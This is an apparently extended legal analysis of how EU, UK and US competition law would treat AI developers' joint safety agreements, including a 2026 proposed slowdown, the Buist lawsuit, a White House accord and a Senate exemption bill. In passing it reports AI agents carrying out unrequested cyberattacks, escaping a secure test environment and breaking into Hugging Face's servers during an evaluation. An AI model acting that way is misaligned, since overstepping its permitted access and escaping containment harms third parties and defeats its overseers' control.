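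A state can shield companies from federal antitrust law, but only if it clearly means to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises what they do. If California required every developer to test for 60 days, each would simply be obeying the law. If it instead let the developers agree on the period, they would probably be protected only if a state official had real power to review and reject their choice.

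## Judging safety agreements under European and British law

American judges may not consider whether an agreement between rivals makes the public safer. European and British judges sometimes may, but the companies have to prove that it does, and the people who benefit usually have to include their own customers. EU and British law also cover agreements made abroad that affect customers in the EU or the UK. Four Californian developers that agreed on a testing period could therefore break both laws even if Congress had exempted their agreement from American antitrust law.

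### Article 101 and its British counterpart

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include limits on production, technical development and investment. Article 101(3) lifts the ban if an agreement meets four conditions:

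1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
4. It does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The companies have to prove all four. Before May 2004 they could ask the European Commission for an exemption in advance. Now they judge for themselves, and may not learn they were wrong until an authority fines them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover or a customer sues.

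Britain's version is the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998. Section 9 of the Act contains much the same exemption, as Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority released guidance on collaborating with other businesses* explains. British law also makes it a crime for individuals to agree with competitors to limit supply, punishable by up to five years in prison. Individuals do not commit the offence if they publish the arrangement in an official gazette before carrying it out. Developers that wanted their safety agreement to be public could easily do this.

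An agreement restricts competition "by object" if it is so harmful by nature that an authority need not prove its effects. Good intentions do not prevent this finding. In 2008 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that Irish beef processors had restricted competition by object when they planned to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter, even though they aimed to rescue it from overcapacity. A shared cap on training compute would probably be treated the same way. The category resembles the American per se rule, except that the companies can still try to prove the four conditions.

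### Restraints that serve a public aim

The Court of Justice has also allowed some restrictions without relying on Article 101(3). In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had prohibited lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that this restricted competition, but held that it did not infringe Article 101(1), because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to protect lawyers' independence and client confidentiality. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules that two banned swimmers had challenged.

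A 2014 case about Italian road haulage is closer to the American engineers' case. A body made up mainly of industry representatives had set minimum charges for haulage, supposedly so that hauliers would not save money by neglecting safety. The hauliers lost, as the engineers had, but this time because of the evidence: the Court accepted road safety as a legitimate aim but found no real link between it and minimum charges. It added that rules on working hours, rest and vehicle inspections would protect the public better.

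In *European Superleague* (2023), the Court limited the *Wouters* defence to agreements that restrict competition by effect. If an agreement restricts competition by object, the companies have to meet the four conditions. The case concerned football's governing bodies, which had required clubs to get their approval before joining a new competition, without clear criteria for granting it. British courts do not have to follow the ruling, which came after Brexit.

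Developers should not rely heavily on *Wouters* under either European or British law. The argument succeeded for a professional body and a sports federation, both of which make rules for a whole activity. Four companies that sell competing products have a weaker claim to regulate their own industry.

### Carmakers that agreed not to clean too well

The closest European precedent concerns diesel exhaust. Carmakers can remove nitrogen oxides from it by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Injecting more cleans the exhaust better but empties the AdBlue tank sooner. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged information about expected consumption. Each company therefore knew that the others would not try to sell a noticeably cleaner car.

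In July 2021 the Commission fined the carmakers €875 million (EUbusiness, *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning*, 2021). Volkswagen owed about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required but avoided competing over it. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, an offence that did not require them to break emissions law. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* notes that this was the first cartel decision based solely on technical development, and that the Commission reduced the fines by 20% because the case was so novel.

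Volkswagen objected that the companies had never put what they discussed into practice, according to PBS's *EU fines German car makers $1 billion over emission collusion*. That does not rebut a charge of restriction by object. But all three companies settled, so no court decided whether the Commission was right to extend cartel law this far.

AI developers would repeat the carmakers' mistake if they all met their legal duties on testing but agreed not to exceed them. An agreement to test more than the law requires has the opposite aim, though it may still restrict competition over speed.

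The same day, the Commission's competition department wrote a letter about other cooperation between the carmakers that the department saw no reason to pursue. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) is unusually helpful because it gives reasons for each item. The last column of this table lists possible parallels in AI.

| What the carmakers did together | Why the department left it alone | Possible AI parallel |
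|---|---|---|
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company set it up separately for its own cars | Shared testing software |
| Wrote minimum specifications for parts | Each company could demand more | A minimum list of safety tests |
| Standardised the filler neck | Any bottle or pump would fit, with no apparent loss of cleaning | A common format for incident reports |
| Planned a refill network | They shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form | Pooled statistics on attacks against models |
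| Prepared a joint position on future laws | It was limited to influencing legislation | A joint reply to a government consultation |

The letter expresses the department's view and is not a formal decision. Still, it suggests a practical test for a safety agreement: whether any developer remains free to build and sell a safer model.

### What sustainability agreements offer

Companies that wanted to cooperate on environmental goals complained for years that competition law was too uncertain. In 2023 the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority responded with guidance, which is the most developed European model for judging agreements that serve a public aim.

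The Commission added a chapter on sustainability to its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The chapter defines sustainability to include economic and social development as well as the environment, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines*. It also contains a "soft safe harbour" for standards. A safe harbour protects conduct from liability if it meets stated conditions. This one is soft because it indicates only that a qualifying standard is unlikely to restrict competition.

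To qualify, companies must let any interested competitor help write the standard, leave outsiders free to ignore it, and leave participants free to go further. They may exchange only the sensitive information they need, and must give everyone fair access to the result. Finally, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined market share must not exceed 20%. Linklaters' *Baby steps* points out that a sustainability standard often does more good the more of the industry it covers, which makes the 20% limit awkward. The leading AI developers could not rely on that limit, so they would have to argue that releasing models later does not significantly reduce quality.

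The guidelines also explain which benefits count towards an exemption. *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* (Czapracka, Harjula and Kuhn, 2023) describes three kinds. The first is a better product for the buyer, such as a model that does not leak files. The second is a benefit to others that the buyer values. For example, a buyer may pay more for a model that refuses to help strangers make weapons. The third is a collective benefit, which reaches a wider group whether or not buyers care about it.

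European law differs most from American law in its treatment of collective benefits, because American law would not count benefits to people who don't buy the product at all. The Commission does count them, but only if the product's buyers are also among those who benefit. For example, cleaner air from cleaner fuel can count because the drivers who pay more for the fuel also breathe the air. Shoppers in Europe who pay more for sustainable cotton gain nothing from cleaner water where the cotton is grown, so that benefit does not count. The law firm Mills & Reeve calls this approach narrower than that of some other competition authorities.

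It is also narrower than what the Commission once accepted. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement by washing machine makers to stop making or importing the least efficient machines. It estimated that the environmental benefit was worth more than seven times the extra cost to buyers, and wrote that this would give consumers a fair share of the benefits even if individual buyers gained nothing. The decision is one of the most useful precedents for developers that want to withdraw their least safe models together, but the 2023 guidelines make it risky to rely on. Colangelo (2024) finds that the Commission has cautiously kept to its traditional position. The lawyer Jean-François Bellis reports in a column for PYMNTS (2023) that some companies say the guidelines discourage them from cooperating at all.

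The CMA's *Green agreements guidance* goes further for agreements that help to combat climate change. Companies may be able to count the benefits of these agreements to all British consumers, including those who never buy the product. For other environmental agreements, they have to show that the product's buyers gain more than they lose.

The CMA also invites companies to discuss planned agreements informally. It told the environmental charity WWF that it did not expect to act against a climate plan for supermarkets, and published its *Informal guidance on WWF's proposal* so that others could proceed with more confidence. It promises not to fine companies that raised an agreement with it and received no objection, provided they disclosed the relevant facts and, as Pinsent Masons notes, keep the agreement under review. The promise does not stop other countries' regulators from acting or prevent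 other claims, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA issues first informal guidance to assist businesses in implementing sustainability agreements* (2023).

### Sixty days under the four conditions

The shared testing period already considered under American law requires four leading developers to wait at least 60 days before releasing a model, though one of them could finish its automated tests in 20. A European authority would first ask whether this agreement restricts competition by object. The developers could reply that 60 days is a minimum, like the carmakers' specifications for parts, and that anyone may test for longer. But the agreement stops the fastest company from releasing a finished model. If the four had also told one another their planned release dates, they would look much more like the carmakers that were fined. They would probably need an exemption whether or not they had shared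 those dates.

**Progress.** Only testing that the agreement adds counts as a benefit. The developers would need evidence, perhaps from their own past releases, that tests find serious faults after day 20. The extra 40 days may achieve nothing for the company with automated tests.

**A fair share for consumers.** Suppose waiting for better models costs European customers €30 million, while the extra testing prevents leaks that would have cost them €10 million. The testing also reduces the chance of a €200 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth €200 million on average. The disaster would harm everyone in Europe equally.

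If 60% of Europeans are customers, their share of the second benefit is €120 million. They gain €130 million in total and lose €30 million, so the agreement passes. If the models are specialised tools used by 5% of Europeans, customers gain at most €20 million and the agreement fails, even though society gains €210 million. The overlap rule is therefore a much smaller obstacle for popular chatbots than for specialised models.

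The one-in-a-thousand figure is the weak point, because the Commission wants benefits to be concrete and verifiable, and nobody can measure a small change in the chance of something that has never happened. If the true figure were one in ten thousand, chatbot customers would gain only €22 million and the agreement would fail.

**Indispensability.** The developers would argue that none of them could wait alone without losing ground to those that released. The Commission accepts that companies may need to cooperate when the first to act alone would lose out. But Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in November 2026 without any agreement, and an authority would ask why the others could not do something similar. Like an American plaintiff, it could also object that a shared list of tests would achieve the same result with less delay, and the developers would struggle to answer.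 They would have a stronger case if the agreement let a developer release early once an independent tester had confirmed its results.

The condition on **remaining competition** is the easiest to meet. The guidelines allow even an agreement that covers a whole industry if the companies still compete vigorously on at least one important aspect, and the four developers would compete on price and the ability of their models. The delay need not make releases less frequent, because a developer can train its next model while it tests the last one.

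The 60-day minimum would therefore probably fail on indispensability, while a common list of tests with independent confirmation would have a reasonable chance.

### Whether the authorities could extend the model to AI

Constantin (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* on 12 September 2026 that Europe has no antitrust waiver to grant and that nobody had asked Brussels for one. The Commission can, however, declare on its own initiative that an agreement does not infringe Article 101 if the EU's public interest requires it. This is not a waiver, because the Commission would have to find that the agreement either falls outside the ban or meets the four conditions. It never used this power in the first two decades after 2004.

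Four days later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called for pacing frontier AI models, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Developers should not treat her speech as permission, especially as Ribera, the competition commissioner, believes that competition itself reduces the risks of AI. As in the United States, companies escape liability when legislation leaves them no choice, but not when officials merely encourage them.

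An informal guidance letter is a more realistic request. According to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement*, the Commission revised its procedure for these letters in 2022 to deal with new or unresolved questions. It first used the revised procedure for competing port operators working together on cleaner equipment and competing carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences jointly. A joint testing scheme would be at least as novel as these plans. Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* warns that some national authorities promise not to fine companies whose plans they have informally approved, but the Commission makes no such promise.

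The EU's definition of sustainability includes social development, so it might be broad enough to cover AI safety, but the British definition is too narrow. Stephenson Harwood's *A green light or a cautious approach* explains that agreements with wider social aims fall outside the green guidance and under the CMA's general rules. The CMA would have to write new guidance, as it has for other sectors. Osborne Clarke's *Competition* (2026) reports that it has published guidance on medicines used in combination and, in March 2026, on cooperation between universities.

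It is harder to say whether AI safety agreements deserve the generous treatment that climate agreements receive. According to Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements*, the CMA justified that treatment by the size of the threat, the level of public concern and Britain's binding commitments. Supporters of similar treatment for AI safety can make a good case on the first two grounds, but AI safety has no equivalent of Britain's legal duty to reach net zero emissions by 2050. It also has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon, which the government can value in pounds. Without some agreed measure, the CMA would have to rely on the developers' own claims about how much danger their agreement prevents.

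## A worked case: the proposed slowdown of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked rival developers to slow down. The leaders of three rivals publicly agreed, and within a week subscribers had sued all four companies. The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, raises the question of how American law treats competitors who openly say they want to slow down for safety.

### From a staff statement to a lawsuit

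In July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI that can automate AI research. They warned that progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that the number of signatories had soon passed 1,200. One of them, John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he would like laboratories to begin designing such tools voluntarily, before the government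 got involved.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

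Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult, and asked the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

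*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement that day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that on 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

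Four consumers filed *Buist* in the Northern District of California on 18 September. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They accuse the four companies of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act and ask for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

### Whether anyone agreed to anything

The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that their leaders held similar opinions. They have no internal emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they rely on executives' statements and press reports, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

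Public statements can help start a case. In 2015 passengers sued four large American airlines whose executives had repeatedly praised "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in adding flights and seats. A judge let the case go ahead in 2016, and two of the airlines later settled for a combined $60 million. But those passengers could also point to years when the airlines had held back capacity. The *Buist* plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei's essay, too soon to point to any slowdown that followed it.

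Their best argument concerns motive. Judges are more willing to infer an agreement when companies do something that would hurt each of them unless the others did it too. The July statement describes slowing down in roughly those terms, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the companies do slow down together, a judge might reasonably suspect that each had some assurance that the others would too. Lehane's remark shows that at least three of them had the opportunity to give that assurance.

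The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. This argument is weaker. A company that asks permission before certain conversations may be trying to avoid an illegal agreement. Altman had just welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, and spoke of beginning "the work of providing this confidence", which could mean testing and has no obvious connection with speed. Lehane could also have been describing ordinary safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic had already come close to a deal to test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*.

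The companies' strongest answer is that nobody has identified the terms of any agreement. In the 1939 case, the cinema chain's letters set out exactly what it wanted, but Amodei's outline of his second step gives no date, compute limit or model to hold back. Karpf, a critic of the plan, describes its proposals as open to revision whenever they hinder Anthropic. Something that loose is hard to call an agreement. OpenAI also kept launching products. On 29 September it presented a large range of them, designed to make AI more capable and independent (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

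SpaceXAI has a further defence because Lehane named only Anthropic and Google as OpenAI's partners in the talks. The public evidence against SpaceXAI is therefore little more than Musk's endorsement of an essay.

The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under its own statute even if nobody accepts it, but customers cannot sue over it under section 1. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had suggested, on a call with investors, terms for ending a price war with its only rival. Amodei's essay is less suspicious than that call, because he asked for the government's permission for the conversations he thought needed it.

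### Whether slower progress is a restraint

Suppose the companies' records showed that all four had promised not to train a larger model for six months. The plaintiffs would then have a strong case, because developers compete largely by improving their models. A judge might treat the promise as a restriction on output that is illegal per se. After the engineers' case of 1978, the companies could not defend the promise by proving that their safety concerns were sincere. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not allege that those concerns are fake.

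The companies would do better to emphasise the common standards in Amodei's second step, which courts judge more leniently. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He wanted companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. A rule that every new model must pass an outside check is fairly close to a technical standard, even if it causes some delay, but a limit on how much any model may improve each year is not. The phrase "unchecked AI progress" could cover either rule, but the plaintiffs can quote Amodei's statement that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities.

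If the judge applied the rule of reason, the plaintiffs would also have to show that customers lacked good alternatives. Meta and the developers of open-weight models are not defendants, so it would matter whether their models are substitutes for the defendants' models, a question that decides many merger cases. The plaintiffs would therefore want the market defined to include only the most capable closed models.

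### What a subscriber lost

To claim damages, the plaintiffs must show that less competition has harmed them as customers. They argue that a slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Paying the same price for a worse product is, in principle, a recognised kind of harm.

Estimating the loss is much harder. Suppose a new model would be worth an extra $5 a month to the average subscriber, and the company would not have charged more for it. If an agreement delayed the model by two months, each subscriber would lose $10. A class of 20 million subscribers would lose $200 million, and triple damages would be $600 million. If the delay were only two weeks, triple damages would be $150 million.

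The parties would dispute every number in that calculation. The plaintiffs would have to identify a delayed model, estimate when it would otherwise have appeared, and show that the agreement caused the delay rather than, say, a failed test or a shortage of chips. The companies could reply that part of the delay had improved the model for subscribers, perhaps by fixing a fault that leaked their files. They could also argue that a programmer who uses Claude all day and someone who asks it for recipes lose amounts too different for them to belong in one class.

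A court order is a more realistic aim, because the plaintiffs would need to show only a threatened loss. The order would probably forbid the companies from agreeing on the pace of development but leave each free to choose its own. That is close to what the plaintiffs say they want. They accept that any company may slow down by itself for safety, and object only to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint. Huamani reports that they also do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

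Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, has warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies govern its safety, yet in their damages claim they count every month of slower progress as a loss. These positions are compatible only if competition makes AI safer as well as speeding its progress, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Subscribers may struggle with claims of this general kind, as another case shows. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft for allegedly undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That case concerned a supplier and its customer, so it is of little use in judging agreements between rivals. The arbitration ruling may not help the *Buist* plaintiffs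 much either, because they are suing the companies whose terms of service they accepted.

On the public evidence, the claim for damages looks weak and the request for a court order somewhat stronger. Much depends on whether a judge lets the plaintiffs see records of the private talks. The companies could lose the case if those records include notes on release dates, though a list of shared safety tests would help them. For now, their best defence is that they never agreed to slow down, which implies that their leaders' statements in September were not promises to do so.

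### Slowing down alone

A developer can lawfully slow down without consulting anyone. Fortune reported that in late September OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Each company had reasons of its own that it could show a court.

As the staff described in July, a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, and the industry may hardly slow down at all. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint helped far less than a common rule.

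How a company announces its decision also matters. A company that says it will wait three months because its security is inadequate has made its own choice, but if it makes the wait conditional on Google and OpenAI doing the same, it comes much closer to proposing a deal. A cautious lawyer would prefer the unconditional announcement, even if the chief executive privately hoped that others would follow.

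The evaluators in Amodei's first step could show rivals that a laboratory had slowed down, without the laboratories having to agree on speed. But evaluators who worked inside several laboratories would need strict rules against sharing one laboratory's plans with another, or the laboratories could reach an illegal agreement through them.

### The White House Accord

Eleven days after the lawsuit began, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for his AI company and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. All four defendants in *Buist* are therefore on the list. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers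 of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
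4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and oversees them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duties, though it states that laws may eventually be appropriate. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

The accord poses little antitrust risk, mainly because each company can carry out all four layers by itself. For the same reason, it is a poor substitute for what Amodei had proposed. None of the layers limits the pace of development, so a company could satisfy all of them and train its next model faster than the last. The accord also lacks the government enforcement that Karpf considers essential to outside monitoring.

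The regular meetings need more care. Trump's signature does not protect the companies if they discuss release dates there, any more than officials' tacit approval protected the oil companies in 1940. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body with no government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could do useful work on tests and incident reports, but three large rivals writing standards in private would attract the same suspicion that led to *Buist*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but still propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

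### Asking Congress to set the pace

Of the three routes, only legislation could impose a real slowdown on every American developer, and the companies may lawfully lobby for it together. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published shortly after the staff statement, treats pacing as control over when anyone in a given country may develop AI above a specified level of capability. Such a law would bind Meta and any newcomer as well as the four defendants, so no company would need its rivals to promise to slow down. It would not bind developers in China, which is one reason the staff asked for an international effort.

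The politics are much less favourable than the law. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" two days after Amodei's essay. Lehane said that OpenAI would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risks, including a framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and was open to a Senate proposal. His test was "whatever we can get through". Claims Journal called the odds of any of them passing in 2026 slim. A law on catastrophic risks might also require only audits and reports. Such a law would be enforceable, unlike the accord, but would not necessarily slow anyone down.

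Amodei had not given up on this route by the end of November. In his second essay, he proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily to follow them.

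## Drafting an antitrust exemption or guidance for safety work

American developers that want legal protection for joint safety work can ask officials or Congress for it. Officials can act within months. Congress is slower, but it can stop customers from suing, which officials cannot. A bill introduced in July 2026 would protect developers that exchange information about dangerous models or agree to delay them. The part on information is fairly careful, but the part on delays would leave room for a cartel and might still be too risky for honest companies to use.

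### What officials can offer

The FTC and the Justice Department can publish guidance on how they expect to use their powers. From 2000 they had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with a "safety zone" for companies that together had no more than 20% of the market. The leading AI developers' combined share would usually have been above that limit, but their lawyers could still use the guidelines to predict how officials would reason.

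The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies were still working on a new version in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several antitrust experts the Chamber consulted wanted safe harbours back, because clear limits make it easier to advise clients.

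A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. Both often take months, according to Just Security, but the delay is partly the agencies' choice. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic cooperation within seven days of getting the information they needed, and they could make the same promise for AI safety requests without a new law.

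Companies can also notify the agencies of joint research to avoid triple damages, but only if they have a written agreement. That requirement rarely suits two researchers who have just found the same fault in their models and want to discuss it the same day.

| Instrument | Speed | What the companies gain | Protection from private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Months to write, then available to everyone | A general idea of how officials will react | None |
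| Business review letter | Often months | The Justice Department's intentions towards one plan | None |
| FTC advisory opinion | Often months | The FTC's view of one plan, which it can later withdraw | None |
| Notification of joint research | Quick, once there is a written agreement | Judgement under the rule of reason | Single damages instead of triple |
| Statute | Often years | A right to cooperate within its terms | Can be complete |

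A judge might find the agencies' view persuasive in a private suit, but would not have to follow it.

### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once had similar worries about warning competitors of cyberattacks. In April 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

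Companies still feared private suits, and in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. It allows private organisations to exchange certain information about threats, and to help one another respond, without breaking antitrust law. Just Security concludes that the Act may have changed little about what was legal but made companies far more certain of what the law allowed.

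The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent for only part of what AI developers want. Two banks can warn each other about a hacker and still compete for every customer, but if two developers agree to delay a release, both sell later. The Act doesn't protect agreements of that kind, or exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition. It is also temporary, and it lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it.

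### Cooperation against distillation

The sponsors of the 2026 bill rely mainly on the example of distillation. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, reports that Chinese laboratories used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a single account might not look suspicious.

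If the same people are also querying OpenAI's and Google's models, the three companies could find them sooner by comparing records. Just Security mentions network origins and hashed prompts as useful to share. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that lets two companies see that they received the same prompt without showing each other its text.

Just Security presumes that current law allows some of this, and Felstead reached a similar conclusion about sharing incident reports. The law is less clear once companies act together on what they have learned. They might want to offer new models only to trusted partners at first, so that distillers have less to copy. But if three developers have similar models and one sells its model openly, a Chinese laboratory can copy that one, and the other two have given up sales for little benefit. Each developer therefore has reason to restrict access only if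 the others do too, and a court might treat an agreement to do so as an illegal limit on output.

Antitrust law probably deters some useful cooperation against distillation, though it is hard to tell how useful. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable while developing its Kimi K3 model, despite the precautions around Fable. That could mean that developers need to cooperate, or that restricting access does not delay copying for long. Customers would also lose something if cooperation succeeded, because distilled models are among the cheap alternatives that hold down the leading developers' prices.

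### The bill, clause by clause

Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced their bill in the Senate on 23 July 2026 as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, also from opposite parties, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9914. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* begins with six risks that cooperation may address:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, distils or develops AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
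2. AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, its users or the government to monitor it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
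6. Someone gains unauthorised access to AI, including by distillation, on behalf of one of the four countries or in a way that creates a substantial risk of the other harms.

The list includes self-improvement but not fraud, leaks of personal data or harm to distressed users. The inclusion of self-improvement matters because Banks presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, but its wording could also protect much of the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September.

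The information clause would let two or more private organisations exchange information or help, including staff and software, to deal with one of these risks. They must act in good faith and for that "exclusive purpose", although an insubstantial part of what they do may serve other purposes. A company that receives information needs internal controls to limit other uses of it. The clause does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Unlike the 2015 Act, the bill does not expressly bar companies from exchanging customer lists or competitive plans. This is perhaps because they would need to share account details to catch distillers, and release dates to coordinate a delay.

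The delay clause would let companies agree to postpone or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, if their only purpose is to reduce the listed risks. Tests can be dangerous too. During one evaluation, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers. Before a delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they do not have to wait for an answer. The department must keep the notice secret and may use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction, a court order to stop.

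If anyone sues, the companies would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. The exemption would also apply to state antitrust laws, to the extent that they are consistent with federal law. The Attorney General could obtain an injunction against an agreement that breaks antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall.

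### Two developers and a 60-day delay

Suppose developers X and Y have each trained a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations. They agree to wait 60 days before releasing either model so that the software's makers can fix the flaws. The bill covers this risk under both offensive cyber weapons and threats to infrastructure. It would not protect the same agreement if X and Y were instead worried that their models encouraged self-harm.

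The developers send their notice on 1 March and start the delay the same day. To write the notice, they must already have discussed when each had planned to release its model. If those talks had failed, they would have exchanged release dates without ever filing a notice. They would then have to persuade a court that the dates were information "relating to" a security risk.

In April a customer sues on behalf of all customers and claims that the delay cost them $40 million, which antitrust law would triple to $120 million. X and Y rely on the exemption, but they have to prove this defence, so they will probably have to hand over internal documents first. X's documents are all about power stations. Y's include an email from a sales manager who welcomed the agreement because Y's model would not have been ready for another 45 days anyway. The agreement therefore delayed Y's model by only 15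 days, while it kept X's finished model off the market for 60.

The judge would have to decide whether holding back X was more than an insubstantial part of Y's purpose. Each company must prove its own motives, so X might keep its protection while Y became liable for the whole $120 million.

If both succeed, the Attorney General can stop the delay only by showing that it makes the listed risks worse. It might, if a careless rival was about to release an equally capable model and power companies needed X's model to find the flaws before attackers did. Harm to customers, however large, would not be a ground for an injunction.

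### Faults that would let a cartel through

The most serious fault is that the companies must prove why they agreed to a delay but not that the delay was necessary. Two developers that sincerely feared self-improving AI could therefore agree to release nothing new for five years. Congress could require a delay to be no longer or broader than reasonably necessary to address the risk, and limit it to perhaps 90 days unless the companies file a fresh notice with new evidence.

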